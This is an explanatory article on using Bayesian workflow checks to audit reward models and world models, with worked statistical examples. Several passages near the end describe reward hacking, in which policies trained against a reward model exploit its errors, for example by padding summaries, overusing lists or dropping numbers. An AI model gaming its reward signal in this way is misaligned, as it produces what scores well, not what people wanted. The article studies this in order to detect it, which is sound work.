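# Bayesian workflow checks for auditing AI reward models and world models

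## Fitted models, reward models and world models

Bayesian statistics is a way of learning from data that assigns a probability distribution to every unknown quantity. An analyst writes down a model of how the data could have arisen and combines it with the collected data to get a distribution over the unknowns. Bayesian statisticians have also developed ways to check whether a fitted model can be trusted. They compare data simulated from the model with real data, vary one input while keeping the others fixed, and examine the model's output in rare and extreme cases. These checks are part of what statisticians call Bayesian workflow.

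The same habits are relevant to two kinds of neural network. A reward model scores an AI system's output, such as a chatbot's answer, and developers then train the system to earn high scores. A world model predicts what will happen next in an environment, and developers train or test other systems inside its predictions. Both networks replace something expensive to use directly, a human judge or the real world, and their errors pass on to the systems that learn from them. No single research programme applies Bayesian workflow to these networks. The existing work is scattered, with some ideas tested and others only argued for, and telling them apart requires some vocabulary.

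### Prior, likelihood and posterior

Suppose an editor wants to know what share of a chatbot's answers contain a factual error. Call the share θ, and to keep the arithmetic small allow it only three values: 10%, 30% or 50%. Before checking anything the editor expects a low rate and gives the three values probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. That is the prior. The editor then checks ten answers and finds three errors. If θ were 10%, three errors in ten would turn up with probability 0.057; for 30% the figure is 0.267, and for 50% it is 0.117. These three numbers, read as a function of θ with the data held fixed, are the likelihood. Multiply each by its prior probability, rescale so that the results sum to one, and the posterior comes out at 0.217, 0.606 and 0.177. The editor now leans towards 30%. In general, with y for the data:

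p(θ | y) ∝ p(θ) × p(y | θ)

When θ is continuous, or when there are thousands of unknowns, the rescaling becomes an integral that usually only a computer can approximate. However accurate the calculation is, the editor can't learn from it whether the model was any good. The likelihood above assumes that errors occur independently across answers. If they cluster in answers about law, the posterior will be wrong even though it looks just as precise.

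### From inference to workflow

*Bayesian workflow* (Gelman, Vehtari and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes Bayesian inference from Bayesian workflow. Inference is the formula above and its computation. Workflow also includes building models before that step, checking and improving them afterward, and comparing several models on the same data. Analysts compare models partly to choose the best one, but also to understand them. When a simple model and an elaborate one give different estimates of some quantity, the analyst learns what the elaborate one is doing, which is often reason enough to fit both.

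Inference alone is not enough. The computation can fail, and the analyst may have to fit simpler models to find out why. In difficult problems, nobody knows the right model in advance. Sometimes two defensible models lead to different conclusions, and Gelman and colleagues then recommend presenting both. They consider it unavoidable that a typical project will produce a series of bad models, some of them due to programming errors.

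The practice is older than its name. According to *Reviews of our Bayesian Workflow book*, a post on Gelman's blog, many Bayesians in the early 1990s considered models "subjective" and therefore exempt from checking. The textbook *Bayesian Data Analysis* broke with that attitude in 1995. The 2020 article credits the general concept, under its present name, to writings by Savage, Gabry and Betancourt from 2016 onwards.

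*Bayesian Workflow book*, the website for the 2026 book by Gelman, Vehtari and nine colleagues, presents Bayesian workflow as a flexible framework, not a checklist or cookbook. According to the blog post *The Bayesian Workflow book is coming!*, the general material fills under 200 pages and the case studies another 300, which suggests how much of the workflow is craft. The post lists experiments on simulated data among the book's novelties. These experiments are useful because a method that cannot recover a quantity from data generated by the very model it is fitting is unlikely to do better with real data.

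### How a reward model learns from choices

The data for a reward model are choices in which a person sees two outputs and picks the better one. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) collected such choices for pairs of one- to two-second video clips from Atari games and simulated robots. Contractors averaged three to five seconds per comparison. For chatbots, the two outputs are answers to the same prompt.

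To get from choices to scores, developers mostly use a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Write r(a) for the score of answer a. Then:

P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

When a reward model gives two answers equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. The higher-scoring answer has a 73% chance if it leads by one point, 88% if it leads by two, and 98% if it leads by four. Elo ratings in chess similarly convert a difference in points into a probability of winning.

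The reward model is a language model with a small extra layer that turns its final internal state into one number. During training, as described in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), the model scores both answers in a pair, and the loss is −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)). The loss is large when the rejected answer scores higher and shrinks towards zero as the chosen answer's score rises further above the rejected answer's. Training adjusts the weights to lower the average loss, usually in a single pass over the data, because further passes tend to overfit.

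Fitting a Bradley-Terry reward model is a form of logistic regression. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) identifies the model as the binary logit model of consumer choice, fitted by maximum likelihood. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) equivalently describes training as moving the predicted win probabilities towards the win rates in the human labels. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (2025) calls the Bradley-Terry form the most common assumption in the field. The usual reward model is therefore an ordinary statistical model of the labels with a very large network inside it, which is the main reason to expect statisticians' checks to apply to it.

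The formula has some consequences that matter for an audit. Only differences between scores enter it, so adding a constant to every score changes no prediction. Since raters compare answers to one prompt at a time, the constant can even vary from prompt to prompt. No quantity of such data will settle whether a score of 3 on one prompt beats a score of 1 on another. (Statisticians call this a failure of identifiability. Christiano and colleagues dealt with it by rescaling the rewards to a mean of zero.)

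The formula also implies that raters almost never make mistakes when the gap in quality is large, but people do. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a 10% chance that the rater answers at random, which keeps every predicted probability between 5% and 95%. The formula also assumes one score for everyone. When groups of raters disagree, according to the economics survey, the fitted score can act as a hidden rule for weighing one group against another.

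Lambert also describes reward models that don't learn from pairs. Outcome reward models estimate the probability that an answer is correct, and process reward models judge each step of a chain of reasoning. An auditor can directly compare the probabilities these models output with observed frequencies, whereas a Bradley-Terry score gives a probability only when it is compared with another answer's score.

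### Optimizing a policy against the score

Developers then use the scores to train the policy, meaning the AI system whose outputs the reward model judges. They do not simply push the score as high as it will go. The policy starts out as a capable language model, and unrestrained optimization would wreck it in pursuit of whatever the reward model happens to overrate. So the usual objective includes a penalty for moving away from the starting point, the reference policy:

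maximize E[r(x, y)] − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here x is a prompt, y is an answer drawn from the policy π, and β is a number the developer chooses. The KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. It is the average, over outputs drawn from the first distribution, of the logarithm of the first distribution's probability divided by the second's, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same. The smaller β is, the further the policy can move from the reference policy to gain reward.

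This problem has an exact solution. For each prompt, the best policy is

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is whatever makes the probabilities sum to one. The proof is short. Write out the KL term, gather everything under one logarithm, and the objective turns into β log Z(x) − β × KL(π ‖ π*). Its first part does not depend on π. A KL divergence cannot fall below zero, so the maximum lies where π equals π*.

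Because of the exponential, a rare answer with a high score can dominate the policy when β is small. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, which the reference policy gives with probabilities 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, and their scores are 0, 1 and 5. The third answer's probability rises from 1% to 2.6% with β = 5, to 56% with β = 1, and to 99.3% with β = 0.5. The policy's behavior on this prompt then depends almost entirely on the score of that one answer, which an auditor who sampled a few dozen typical answers might never have seen.

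The solution has the same form as a posterior, with the reference policy in the role of the prior and the exponentiated score in the role of the likelihood. The likeness is only formal, since exp(r/β) is not the probability of any observed data. A constant added to all the scores for one prompt cancels against Z(x), so the ambiguity in Bradley-Terry scores does not change the optimum, but it does mislead an auditor who ranks prompts by raw score. Real training only approximates π*, and current recipes include other stages. Lambert describes reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers and the merging of several specialist models into one, so an audit of the reward model covers only one of several influences on the finished system.

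### What a world model takes in and gives out

A world model takes the history so far and an action, and predicts what comes next. Many also predict a reward and whether the episode has ended. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (Singh, 2026) examines a world model of ANYmal D, a four-legged robot. The state consists of 45 numbers: the body's velocity and rotation, the direction of gravity, and the angle, speed and torque of each of twelve joints. The network takes the last 32 states and the commands sent to the joints, then predicts the change to the next state and a variance for that prediction. A second network predicts which feet touch the ground and whether the episode is over.

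One step covers only a fiftieth of a second, so the program predicts further ahead by feeding each prediction back in as the next input. This produces a sequence called a rollout, over which small errors can grow. This simulator's designers train walking policies on rollouts of 100 steps, or two seconds.

Some of this field's terms can mislead statisticians. *DreamTest* (2026), which adapts a widely used design from the Dreamer family of agents, describes a network with a "prior" and a "posterior". The posterior is an estimate of the environment's hidden state at one moment, given the current observation, and the prior is a prediction of the same state without that observation. Neither is a distribution over the network's weights, so a world model can have a posterior in this sense even if its weights are a single point estimate.

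Some world models predict images. *DiWA* (2025) starts from two camera frames of a robot, predicts 80 steps ahead in a compressed internal code, and decodes the result into video, though its training sequences were only 50 steps long. On held-out recordings, the arm and objects stayed in the right places in the predicted video. However, realistic video is weak evidence that a model is accurate. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) argues that convincing visual rollouts do not establish that a model has captured the variables a laboratory would measure. It also points out that a policy tested inside a learned simulator is tested against that simulator's physics.

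Other world models are used for planning. In *Online World Modeling Enables Real-World Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observation* (2026), a robot pushes a block. A planner chooses the robot's movements by running candidate sequences of actions through the world model and favouring those with the highest predicted reward. The predicted futures are encoded inside the network, and no one needs to look at them as long as they let the planner rank the candidates well.

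In its loosest use, "world model" covers language models that encode some domain without having a state variable for it. Jesson, Beltran-Velez and Blei (2024), in *Can Generative AI Solve Your In-Context Learning Problem?*, gave Llama-2 7B a few labelled examples and then a new case. It frequently labelled phrases from film reviews correctly, but on average it did no better than chance at telling whether two medical questions meant the same thing. Whatever such a model encodes about films or medicine is spread through its weights, and an auditor examines it by asking the model questions. The tasks involve no actions either, so "world model" is a stretch, but the problem of when to trust the predictions is the same.

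### What corresponds to what

In the scheme of *Aggregated Posterior Predictive Checks for Generative Modeling* (Dutta and Moran, 2026), a predictive check needs a source of replicated data, a number to compute from a dataset (the test quantity), and real data on which to compute the same number. Both reward models and world models have counterparts to all three.

| | Bayesian statistical model | Reward model | World model |
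|---|---|---|---|
| Real data | Measurements | Human choices between pairs of answers | Recorded states and actions |
| Replicated data | Datasets simulated from the fitted model | Choices simulated for the same pairs, with probability σ(r(a) − r(b)) | Rollouts from recorded starting points under the recorded actions |
| Test quantity, for example | The mean or the maximum | How often the longer answer wins | How often the robot falls |
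| Prior | Explicit | None over the weights | None over the weights |
| Posterior | A distribution over parameters | Usually one set of weights | One set of weights, or a handful of networks |
| Loosest point | The choice of model | It scores answers and cannot generate them | It may give one future where a distribution is needed |

Reward models can be checked more fully than the reward-model column suggests. A reward model cannot generate replicated answers, but it can generate replicated choices if someone supplies the pairs of answers. Statisticians do the same with regression when they simulate outcomes and keep the predictors fixed. The check depends on which pairs are supplied, and pairs from the reference policy provide little information about the strange answers an optimized policy may produce, as the three-answer example above suggests.

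Datasets replicated from a world model should vary between simulations about as much as reality does, but a network that predicts a single next state gives the same rollout every time. Adding a variance output should help, but it doesn't in the ANYmal simulator because the released training loss is smallest at zero variance. Singh found that the predicted variance collapses as a result.

The networks have almost nothing in the prior and posterior rows. Starting weights and regularization constrain a network somewhat as a prior would, and several trained copies can substitute for a posterior, but neither is a probability distribution that anyone wrote down and would defend.

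### Checks without a prior

Gelman, Vehtari and McElreath (2025) argue in *Statistical Workflow* that this does not disqualify the checks. Their article covers what each part of an analysis looks like without Bayesian methods. It opens a special issue of a Royal Society journal, which was announced in *15 new articles on statistical workflow* (May 2026).

They observe that simulating data for a predictive check requires only a sampling distribution, p(y | θ). An analyst without a prior can plug in the best estimate of θ, or draw θ from a rough distribution that represents the uncertainty. The purpose is to find out where the model fails, not to reject it, since the analyst already knew that almost every model is wrong.

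Checks on simulated data need a little more adjustment when there is no prior. A Bayesian draws a "true" θ from the prior, simulates data from it, fits the model and checks whether the fit recovers θ. Without a prior, the analyst picks the true value by hand and repeats the simulation and fit many times. The accuracy of the estimates and intervals will depend on the value picked, so the analyst tries several reasonable ones. Gelman and colleagues consider this worthwhile, even necessary, for complex fitting methods in machine learning. They add that their own applied work is not fully Bayesian, because they rarely assume they have listed every possible model.

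They also concede that, in either camp, an analyst who responds to each misfit by enlarging the model until it fits will end up ruling out data patterns that were legitimate but unlikely.

The argument is convincing for predictive checks, which require only simulations, but it needs amending for checks that try to recover a known truth. The article's worked example is a regression with two parameters, where it makes sense to check whether the fit recovers them. In a neural network, swapping two hidden units along with their connections gives different weights that compute the same function. An auditor can therefore reasonably hope to recover only the model's behaviour, meaning the preferences that a reward model predicts or the states that a world model predicts.

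### Which transfers exist

Early work on reward learning already included a simulated-data check, though not under that name. Alongside their human raters, Christiano and colleagues used a synthetic rater whose choices exactly followed a known reward, and measured how well the resulting policy performed on that reward. This tests the whole pipeline at once, so it would not show where in the scoring an error occurs.

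Jesson and colleagues published a predictive check for language models that requires no explicit posterior. The model extends a dataset with examples it generates until there are enough of them to stand in for the missing parameters. The researchers proved that, under stated conditions, this gives the same answer as the ordinary check in the limit of infinite length, and they tried it on tabular, image and language tasks. Dutta and Moran did comparable work for generative networks with hidden variables. These networks resemble the internals of many world models, but they do not take actions as input.

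For world models proper, Singh audited 101 trained simulators, comparing training on the model's own rollouts with training to predict one step ahead. The rollout-trained simulator was more accurate over 368 steps on all ten held-out episodes, but less accurate over a single step. This is a published check of simulated against recorded data at the horizon that matters, though it covers only one robot with one gait, and the recordings themselves came from a physics simulator. Singh does not present the audit as Bayesian workflow.

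The gap is in the checks on reward models. An auditor could simulate a set of choices from a reward model's own probabilities and compare them with human choices on a test quantity picked for the purpose. This still seems to be only a proposal, even though the simulation takes almost no compute with the Bradley-Terry formula. Combining the separate checks into one audit is also a proposal, for both reward models and world models.

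## How a predictive check works

If a fitted model describes well how the data arose, datasets simulated from it should resemble the real one. To check this, an analyst draws one set of parameter values from the posterior, uses it to simulate a dataset of the same size and form as the real data, and computes a test quantity from the simulated dataset, such as the maximum. The analyst repeats this a few thousand times and looks at where the real maximum falls in the distribution of simulated maximums.

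The simulated datasets are draws from the posterior predictive distribution:

p(y_rep | y) = ∫ p(y_rep | θ) p(θ | y) dθ

Here y is the real data and y_rep is a replicated dataset. The integral averages the model's predictions over all values of θ, weighted by their posterior probability. Drawing θ from the posterior and then y_rep given that θ produces draws from this average, so there is no need to solve the integral.

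The posterior predictive p-value condenses the comparison into one number:

p = Pr(T(y_rep) ≥ T(y) | y)

where T is the test quantity. In practice p is the share of replicated datasets whose test quantity is at least as large as the real one. A value close to 0 or to 1 means that the model seldom produces data like the real data in this respect. Gelman and Shalizi (2013), in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, give this formula but find graphs more informative. A p-value of 0.001 doesn't tell the analyst whether the real maximum is slightly too large for the model or absurdly so, and a histogram does.

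### Checks before fitting

An analyst can run the same simulation before looking at any data, by drawing θ from the prior. The simulated datasets then come from the prior predictive distribution:

p(y) = ∫ p(y | θ) p(θ) dθ

The check compares simulated data with general knowledge of the subject. *BDA lecture 8a*, a set of slides from Aki Vehtari's course on Bayesian data analysis, has an example about fine particles in the air, which 2,980 ground monitors measured around the world. With vague priors on the parameters, some of the simulated air was denser than a neutron star, which is clearly impossible even without the monitor data.

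The combined effect of several priors can be hard to anticipate. In *Bayesian workflow*, Gelman and colleagues simulated 1,000 datasets from a logistic regression with 100 data points, giving every coefficient the same prior. With two yes-or-no predictors, the share of positive outcomes could fall almost anywhere between 0 and 1. With 15 predictors, it was usually close to 0 or 1. Each prior was weak on its own, but together they amounted to a strong assumption that nearly all outcomes in a dataset would be alike.

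### Twenty answers in order

Suppose the editor from the earlier example now checks 20 of the chatbot's answers in the order it gave them, and writes 1 for an answer with a factual error and 0 for one without:

0 0 0 0 0 1 1 1 1 1 1 0 0 0 0 0 1 1 1 1

An editor finds errors in 10 of 20 answers. The editor models each answer as having the same probability θ of containing an error, independently of the others. If every value of θ between 0 and 1 was equally likely beforehand, the posterior is a beta distribution (a standard family for unknown proportions) with parameters 11 and 11, which is symmetric around 0.5. To make a replicated dataset, the editor draws a θ from this posterior and simulates 20 answers, each with probability θ of containing an error.

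When the test quantity is the error rate, the replicated datasets contain ten errors on average, the same number as the real dataset. The p-value is 0.56, and it exceeds one half only because ties count toward it. The check therefore shows no misfit in the error rate.

Another statistic is the number of switches, the places where a 0 follows a 1 or a 1 follows a 0. The real series has three. Replicated series have 9.1 on average, and only 0.8% of them have three or fewer. The formula above gives the share with three or more, so p is 0.997. The errors come in clumps, perhaps because the questions came in batches by topic, and a model of independent answers rarely produces such clumps.

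*Bayesian Data Analysis* uses switches in the same way. *Checking the asumption of independence in binomial trials using posterior predictive checking* extends its example to 90 appointments for a psychology study, of which participants kept 55. The series switched between kept and missed appointments 28 times, while the model produced 42 switches on average, giving a p-value of 0.0071. The model failed the check because people tended to miss the early morning, lunchtime and late afternoon slots, a pattern that was easy to find once someone looked for it.

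The editor would have learned nothing by checking only the error rate, even with a larger sample, because fitting sets the model's one parameter to match that rate. A predictive check can reveal only faults that change its test quantity. Here, the hidden fault also makes the editor's posterior too narrow.

### Choosing the test quantity

*BDA lecture 8a* recommends checking a quantity whose distribution barely depends on the model's parameters. Fitting the model can do little to make such a quantity, which statisticians call ancillary, match the data. The number of switches is fairly close to ancillary, because moving θ from 0.5 to 0.3 lowers the expected number only from 9.5 to 8. The slides illustrate the advice with 66 measurements of the time light takes to travel 7,422 metres, made by the astronomer Simon Newcomb in 1882. A normal distribution fitted to them matches their variance easily,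 because one of its two parameters sets the variance. But it almost never generates a minimum as low as Newcomb's lowest measurement. The slides also warn that the mean, the default in a popular plotting package, is usually a bad choice.

The choice of test quantity also depends on what the model is for. *model checking*, a set of online notes, lists the quantities that *Bayesian Data Analysis* uses for a survey that followed adolescents over several years: the share who never smoked, the share who smoked in every wave, and the share who began as non-smokers and ended as smokers. A researcher on smoking would want the model to get these right. In 1996 Gelman, Meng and Stern let the test quantity depend on the parameters as well as the data. An analyst can then measure, for example, how far the points lie from the regression line, recomputing the line for each draw of θ. Whatever the test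 quantity, quite different models can pass the same check, a problem that *Posterior Predictive Null Checks* (Moran, Cunningham and Blei, 2021) set out to address.

### Why p-values gather around one half

The mean fails as a test quantity because the analyst uses the data twice, once to fit the model and again to judge it. This double use affects nearly all posterior predictive checks, though the mean is an extreme case.

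Suppose measurements follow a normal distribution with unknown mean μ and known standard deviation σ, and the prior on μ is flat. After n measurements with average ȳ, the posterior for μ is normal, with mean ȳ and variance σ²/n. The average of a replicated dataset varies around μ with a further variance of σ²/n. Replicated averages are therefore centred on ȳ with variance 2σ²/n, so exactly half of them exceed ȳ, and the p-value for the average is 0.5 whatever the data were.

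*Population Predictive Checks* (Moran, Blei and Ranganath, 2019) gives an example in which the test quantity is the mean. The posterior predictive p-value goes to 0.5 whether the data come from a normal distribution or from a Cauchy distribution, whose tails are so heavy that it has no mean. With most test quantities, the p-value moves only partway toward 0.5. When the model is correct, a classical p-value is uniformly distributed, so it falls below 0.05 in one dataset out of twenty, while posterior predictive p-values cluster around 0.5. The predictive check therefore raises fewer false alarms than the nominal rate, but it may also miss a wrong model.

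Whether this is a defect is disputed. In *Discussion with Sander Greenland on posterior predictive checks*, Gelman (2014) responds to the epidemiologist's worry about calibration by saying there is no calibration problem. The p-value is the probability, under the fitted model, that replicated data will be more extreme than the real data, and on that reading it needs no correction. That settles what a single p-value means, but it doesn't help an analyst who has picked a quantity like the mean above, which gives the same answer for every dataset. An analyst who needs a known rate of false alarms also still needs uniform p-values.

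### Holding data back

The obvious remedy is to judge the model on data not used to fit it. In the holdout predictive check of Moran, Blei and Ranganath, the analyst splits the data once, computes the posterior from one part, and compares replicated datasets with the other part. In the normal example, suppose the two parts have n₁ and n₂ measurements. The replicated averages vary around the first part's average with variance σ²/n₁ + σ²/n₂. If the model is right, the second part's real average varies around the first part's with the same variance, so the p-value is uniform again.

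Holding out data leaves less for fitting the posterior, which can make a fault harder to detect. In the experiments in *Population Predictive Checks*, however, the holdout check detected faults more often than earlier methods that recalibrate the ordinary p-value. *Split Predictive Checks* (Li and Huggins, 2022) describes a three-way trade-off between keeping computation low, working for any model and being well calibrated. It classes the holdout check as well calibrated but computationally demanding.

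Leave-one-out checking withholds only one observation at a time. The analyst fits the model to all the others, predicts the missing one, and repeats this for every observation. Refitting each time would require as many fits as there are observations, so statisticians usually fit the model once to all the data and reweight the posterior draws, giving more weight to draws under which the left-out observation was improbable. For time series, a more natural variant is to predict each observation from only the earlier ones.

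### The probability integral transform

Leave-one-out checking produces one prediction per observation, and the predictions may differ in centre and spread. The probability integral transform puts them on a common scale by replacing each observation with the probability that the model assigned to that value or anything lower. If a forecast gave a 30% chance that the temperature would be at most 12 degrees, and it was exactly 12, the transformed value is 0.30.

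When the predictions are right, these values are uniform between 0 and 1. This follows from the definition of the predictive distribution function F, where F(y) is the probability of a value no higher than y. F(Y) is at most u exactly when Y falls in the lowest share u of the distribution, which happens with probability u. In a histogram, too many values near 0 and 1 mean that the predictions were too narrow, a hump in the middle means they were too wide, and a slope means they were off to one side.

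For binary outcomes, the cumulative distribution function F jumps, so the usual adjustment is to pick a random point within each jump. If the editor's model gives errors a probability of 0.5, each correct answer gets a random value below 0.5 and each error gets one above it. A histogram of the 20 values would then look uniform even though the errors are clumped, because it doesn't show the order of the answers.

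If the analyst computes the transform from the posterior given all the data, they use each observation both to fit the model and to check it, which pulls the values towards one half. Leaving each observation out of its own prediction removes this pull, but the values are still not independent, because each observation helps to fit the model that predicts the others. In the normal example, the difference between an observation and the average of the rest is proportional to its difference from the overall average. Those differences sum to zero, so if some values are high, others must be low. As a result, the values are spread more evenly than independent draws would be, and a test designed for independent draws tolerates too much irregularity and misses real faults.

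Tesso and Vehtari (2026), in *LOO-PIT predictive model checking*, proved how this dependence behaves in general. They write each value as the ideal uniform one plus small corrections, the largest of which comes from the error in the estimated parameters. Nearly the same error enters all the values. To leading order, the covariance it creates between the values for observations i and j is

(1/n) × f_iᵀ I⁻¹ f_j

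where f_i is the rate at which the i-th value changes with the parameters, and I is the Fisher information, which measures how much one observation reveals about them. The dependence within any pair therefore fades as 1/n. It also spreads with the complexity of the model, since a model with more parameters has more directions in which a shared error can move the values together. The ratio to watch is the effective number of parameters to the number of observations. The proof assumes identifiable parameters, so it does not directly cover the weights of a neural network, though models with many parameters for their data are the ones it gives most reason to worry about.

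In a large dataset, the correlation between any two values is tiny, but the number of pairs grows as n², so a test that pools all the values can still give wrong results. Tesso and Vehtari instead compute a p-value at each point, convert it to tan((0.5 − p)π), and average the results. The conversion gives a uniform p-value a Cauchy distribution, whose tails are so heavy that correlation hardly alters them. A p-value of 0.001 becomes about 318, so a few very small p-values can dominate the average. In simulations and on real data, the new tests were much more powerful than standard tests that assume independence.

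### The golf putts

All these methods reuse or ration one dataset. An example in *Bayesian workflow* shows how much more a new dataset can reveal. The data were the success rates of professional golfers' putts at distances up to about 20 feet, and the obvious model, a logistic regression on distance, fitted them poorly. Gelman and colleagues then built a model from geometry. A ball of radius r aimed at a hole of radius R from a distance x goes in if the angle of the shot is off by less than arcsin((R − r)/x). If the golfer's angular errors are normal with standard deviation σ, then

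P(success) = 2Φ(arcsin((R − r)/x) / σ) − 1

where Φ is the normal distribution function. With a single parameter, estimated at 1.53 degrees, this model fitted much better than the logistic regression did with two.

Several years later, Mark Broadie supplied a far larger dataset, with putts from up to 75 feet. Beyond 20 feet, the golfers succeeded less often than the model predicted, because a long putt needs the right speed as well as the right angle and the model had no term for speed. Broadie had already proposed one, in which the golfer aims a foot past the hole, the error in distance grows in proportion to the length of the shot, and the ball drops if it would have rolled no more than three feet past the hole.

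At first, the fitting algorithm for the repaired model did not converge, and the fitted curve was off at middle distances. The shortest putts caused the trouble. Golfers had holed 182,899 of 183,020 putts from about a foot away, and counts that large force the curve to pass almost exactly through those points and fit the other distances worse. Gelman and colleagues added an error term, which has no meaning in golf, to let the success rate at each distance differ slightly from the formula. The model then fitted to within half a percentage point at most distances. The estimated angular error was 1.02 degrees, the distance error was about 8%, and the typical departure from the formula was 0.3 percentage points.

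With a standard ball and hole, the first model gives a 6.4% chance of success from 50 feet, and the repaired model's geometry gives 2.7%. No check on the original data could have revealed this difference, because those data contained no long putts. The estimate of angular error also fell by a third, perhaps partly because the new golfers were better at short putts. But the first model had probably also been counting errors of speed as errors of aim, which went unnoticed because it fit the original data well.

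### What a check is for

In 1980, the statistician George Box described criticism of a model as a confrontation with the data, a phrase Blei (2011) quotes in the lecture *Posterior Predictive Checks*. Box used the prior predictive distribution, and Donald Rubin proposed using the posterior predictive distribution in 1984. Both methods test a model without comparing it to a rival. Bayesians who held that learning consists of updating the probabilities of competing models saw no place for such a test.

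Gelman and Shalizi side with Box and Rubin. Their aim, as in *Statistical Workflow*, is to learn how a model fails, not to reject it. They describe a study of how redrawing electoral districts affects partisan bias in US state legislatures. Under the usual model, redistricting shifts the bias by a constant amount, so a graph of bias before and after would show two parallel lines. When the researchers plotted the data, the lines weren't parallel. Redistricting had mainly pulled bias towards zero, whichever party the bias had favoured. The researchers changed their conclusion to match this pattern, which a p-value alone wouldn't have suggested.

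They also use the philosopher Deborah Mayo's standard for success. Passing a check counts in a model's favour only if the check was severe, meaning that it would probably have caught an error if there had been one. By this standard, passing the editor's check on the error rate does not count in the model's favour.

*Gelman at the PSA* (2016), a post on Mayo's blog, replies that predictive checks are closer to ordinary testing than Gelman suggests. In 2002, large randomized trials found more heart disease among women on hormone replacement therapy, overturning the accepted belief that it protected them. The researchers first had to show that chance was an unlikely explanation, and the post argues that posterior predictive p-values work by essentially the same logic. This seems right about the first step, since an analyst has to know that a discrepancy is more than noise before interpreting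 it, but most of what Gelman and Shalizi value comes after that step.

Kruschke, a psychologist responding to Gelman and Shalizi, argues that a failed check can have more than one explanation. The editor's three switches could mean that the error rate depends on the topic, or that one wrong answer makes the chatbot more likely to get the next one wrong, and the count does not distinguish between the two. Kruschke would therefore have the analyst write down and estimate an expanded model that contains the possible explanations. Gelman and Shalizi also favour expanding models, so they and Kruschke disagree mostly about whether a check is of much use before anyone has an alternative model. The golf example suggests that it is, because the failure at long distances was informative even to someone with no theory of putting speed.

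The more serious objection, which *Statistical Workflow* also raises, is that repeatedly repairing a model overfits it to the data. If the data had come out differently, the analyst would have kept the original model, and the final posterior doesn't account for this. Gelman and colleagues concede the point, citing their own 2020 election forecast for *The Economist*, which gave Joe Biden a 99% chance of winning the national vote. They thought this was too high, went back to the code, found bugs, and ended up at 98%. They might never have looked if the first number had seemed plausible, so they accept that the final probabilities have no fully Bayesian interpretation.

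They reply that each change has to make sense for the subject, should bring in more information where possible, and exposes the new model to further checks, so the workflow isn't a search for the best-fitting model. They argue that a model which has survived severe tests is often more trustworthy than one fixed in advance and never tested. This defence is convincing for the speed term, since any golfer would have said that speed matters. It is weaker for the extra error term, which was added only because the model fitted badly without it. The repaired model's half-point accuracy was measured on the same putts that prompted the repair, so nobody has yet put it through the kind of test that the earlier model failed.

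## Uncertainty for networks that have no posterior

Most reward models and world models have one set of weights and no posterior, so an auditor can't sample the parameter values that a predictive check needs. If the auditor instead simulates every dataset from the same weights, the simulations include the chance variation in the data but leave out the uncertainty about the weights. They therefore vary too little, and the check raises too many false alarms.

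In the normal example from the previous section, a holdout check with n measurements in each half has a held-out average that varies around the fitted mean with variance 2σ²/n, but averages simulated from the fitted mean alone have variance σ²/n. A test that should raise a false alarm 5% of the time therefore does so 17% of the time. In a large network, the missing variance also depends on the input. It may be small for an answer that resembles thousands in the training data and very large for an answer unlike any of them.

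Ignoring uncertainty also makes individual predictions overconfident. If a reward model gives one answer a two-point lead, that answer's chance of winning is 88% when the lead is treated as exact. If the lead is instead normally distributed with a mean of two and a standard deviation of two, the average chance of winning falls to about 77%. To estimate that spread, researchers need a substitute for the posterior.

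### Ensembles

The simplest substitute for a posterior is to train several networks on the same data with different random seeds. Each answer then gets several scores, and wide disagreement among them is a warning that the data did not determine what the score should be.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested this on reward models. They pretrained T5, a Google language model, five times from scratch at each of three sizes, then fine-tuned every copy five times for each task. Bradley-Terry training leaves an arbitrary constant in the scores for each prompt. If the members of an ensemble have different constants, the median and minimum of their scores are meaningless, so the researchers added a small penalty that pulls the sum of the two scores in each training pair towards zero.

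The 25 reward models of a given size performed almost equally well on data like the training data. The largest ones agreed with human choices between summaries 71.4% of the time, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But two models with different pretraining disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 candidates was best. Their rankings diverged further once a policy had trained against one of them.

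The pretraining seed mattered more than the fine-tuning seed, because reward models that shared their pretraining tended to overrate the same answers. Ensembles of five picked the best summary from a set of candidates, and a larger reward model compared the pick with an ordinary summary. The pick won 90% of the time when the members differed in pretraining and 87.3% when they differed only in fine-tuning, compared with 85.3% for a single reward model. The larger model was trained on the same human choices, so it may have shared some of their errors. A separate language model not trained on those choices also favoured the ensembles, but it found more reward hacking.

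Ensembles did not help where every member made the same mistake, and Eisenstein and colleagues describe five such cases. A chatbot trained for helpfulness put about half of its answers in list form, compared with 8% in the human preference data. Summarization models trained for quality wrote summaries that were twice as long and copied longer passages from the source. Those trained for factual accuracy wrote shorter summaries and left out numbers. The researchers' explanation is that ensembles measure uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad answers but underestimate it far from the training data, where all the members may extrapolate in the same wrong direction. Optimization can move a policy into that region.

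Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, give the algebra. If J judges have errors with the same variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ, the error of their mean score has variance

σ² × (1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J)

If the errors of J judges each have variance σ² and every pair has correlation ρ, the error variance of their average is σ²(1 + (J − 1)ρ)/J. With ρ = 0, this falls as 1/J. With ρ = 0.5, four judges reduce it only as much as 1.6 independent ones would, and no number of judges reduces it more than two independent ones would. Afrin and Shihab measured real reward models against a held-out one and found that four were equivalent to about 1.5 independent models. The expected disagreement among the judges is σ²(1 − ρ)(J − 1)/J, so as ρ grows, they agree more while their average becomes less accurate.

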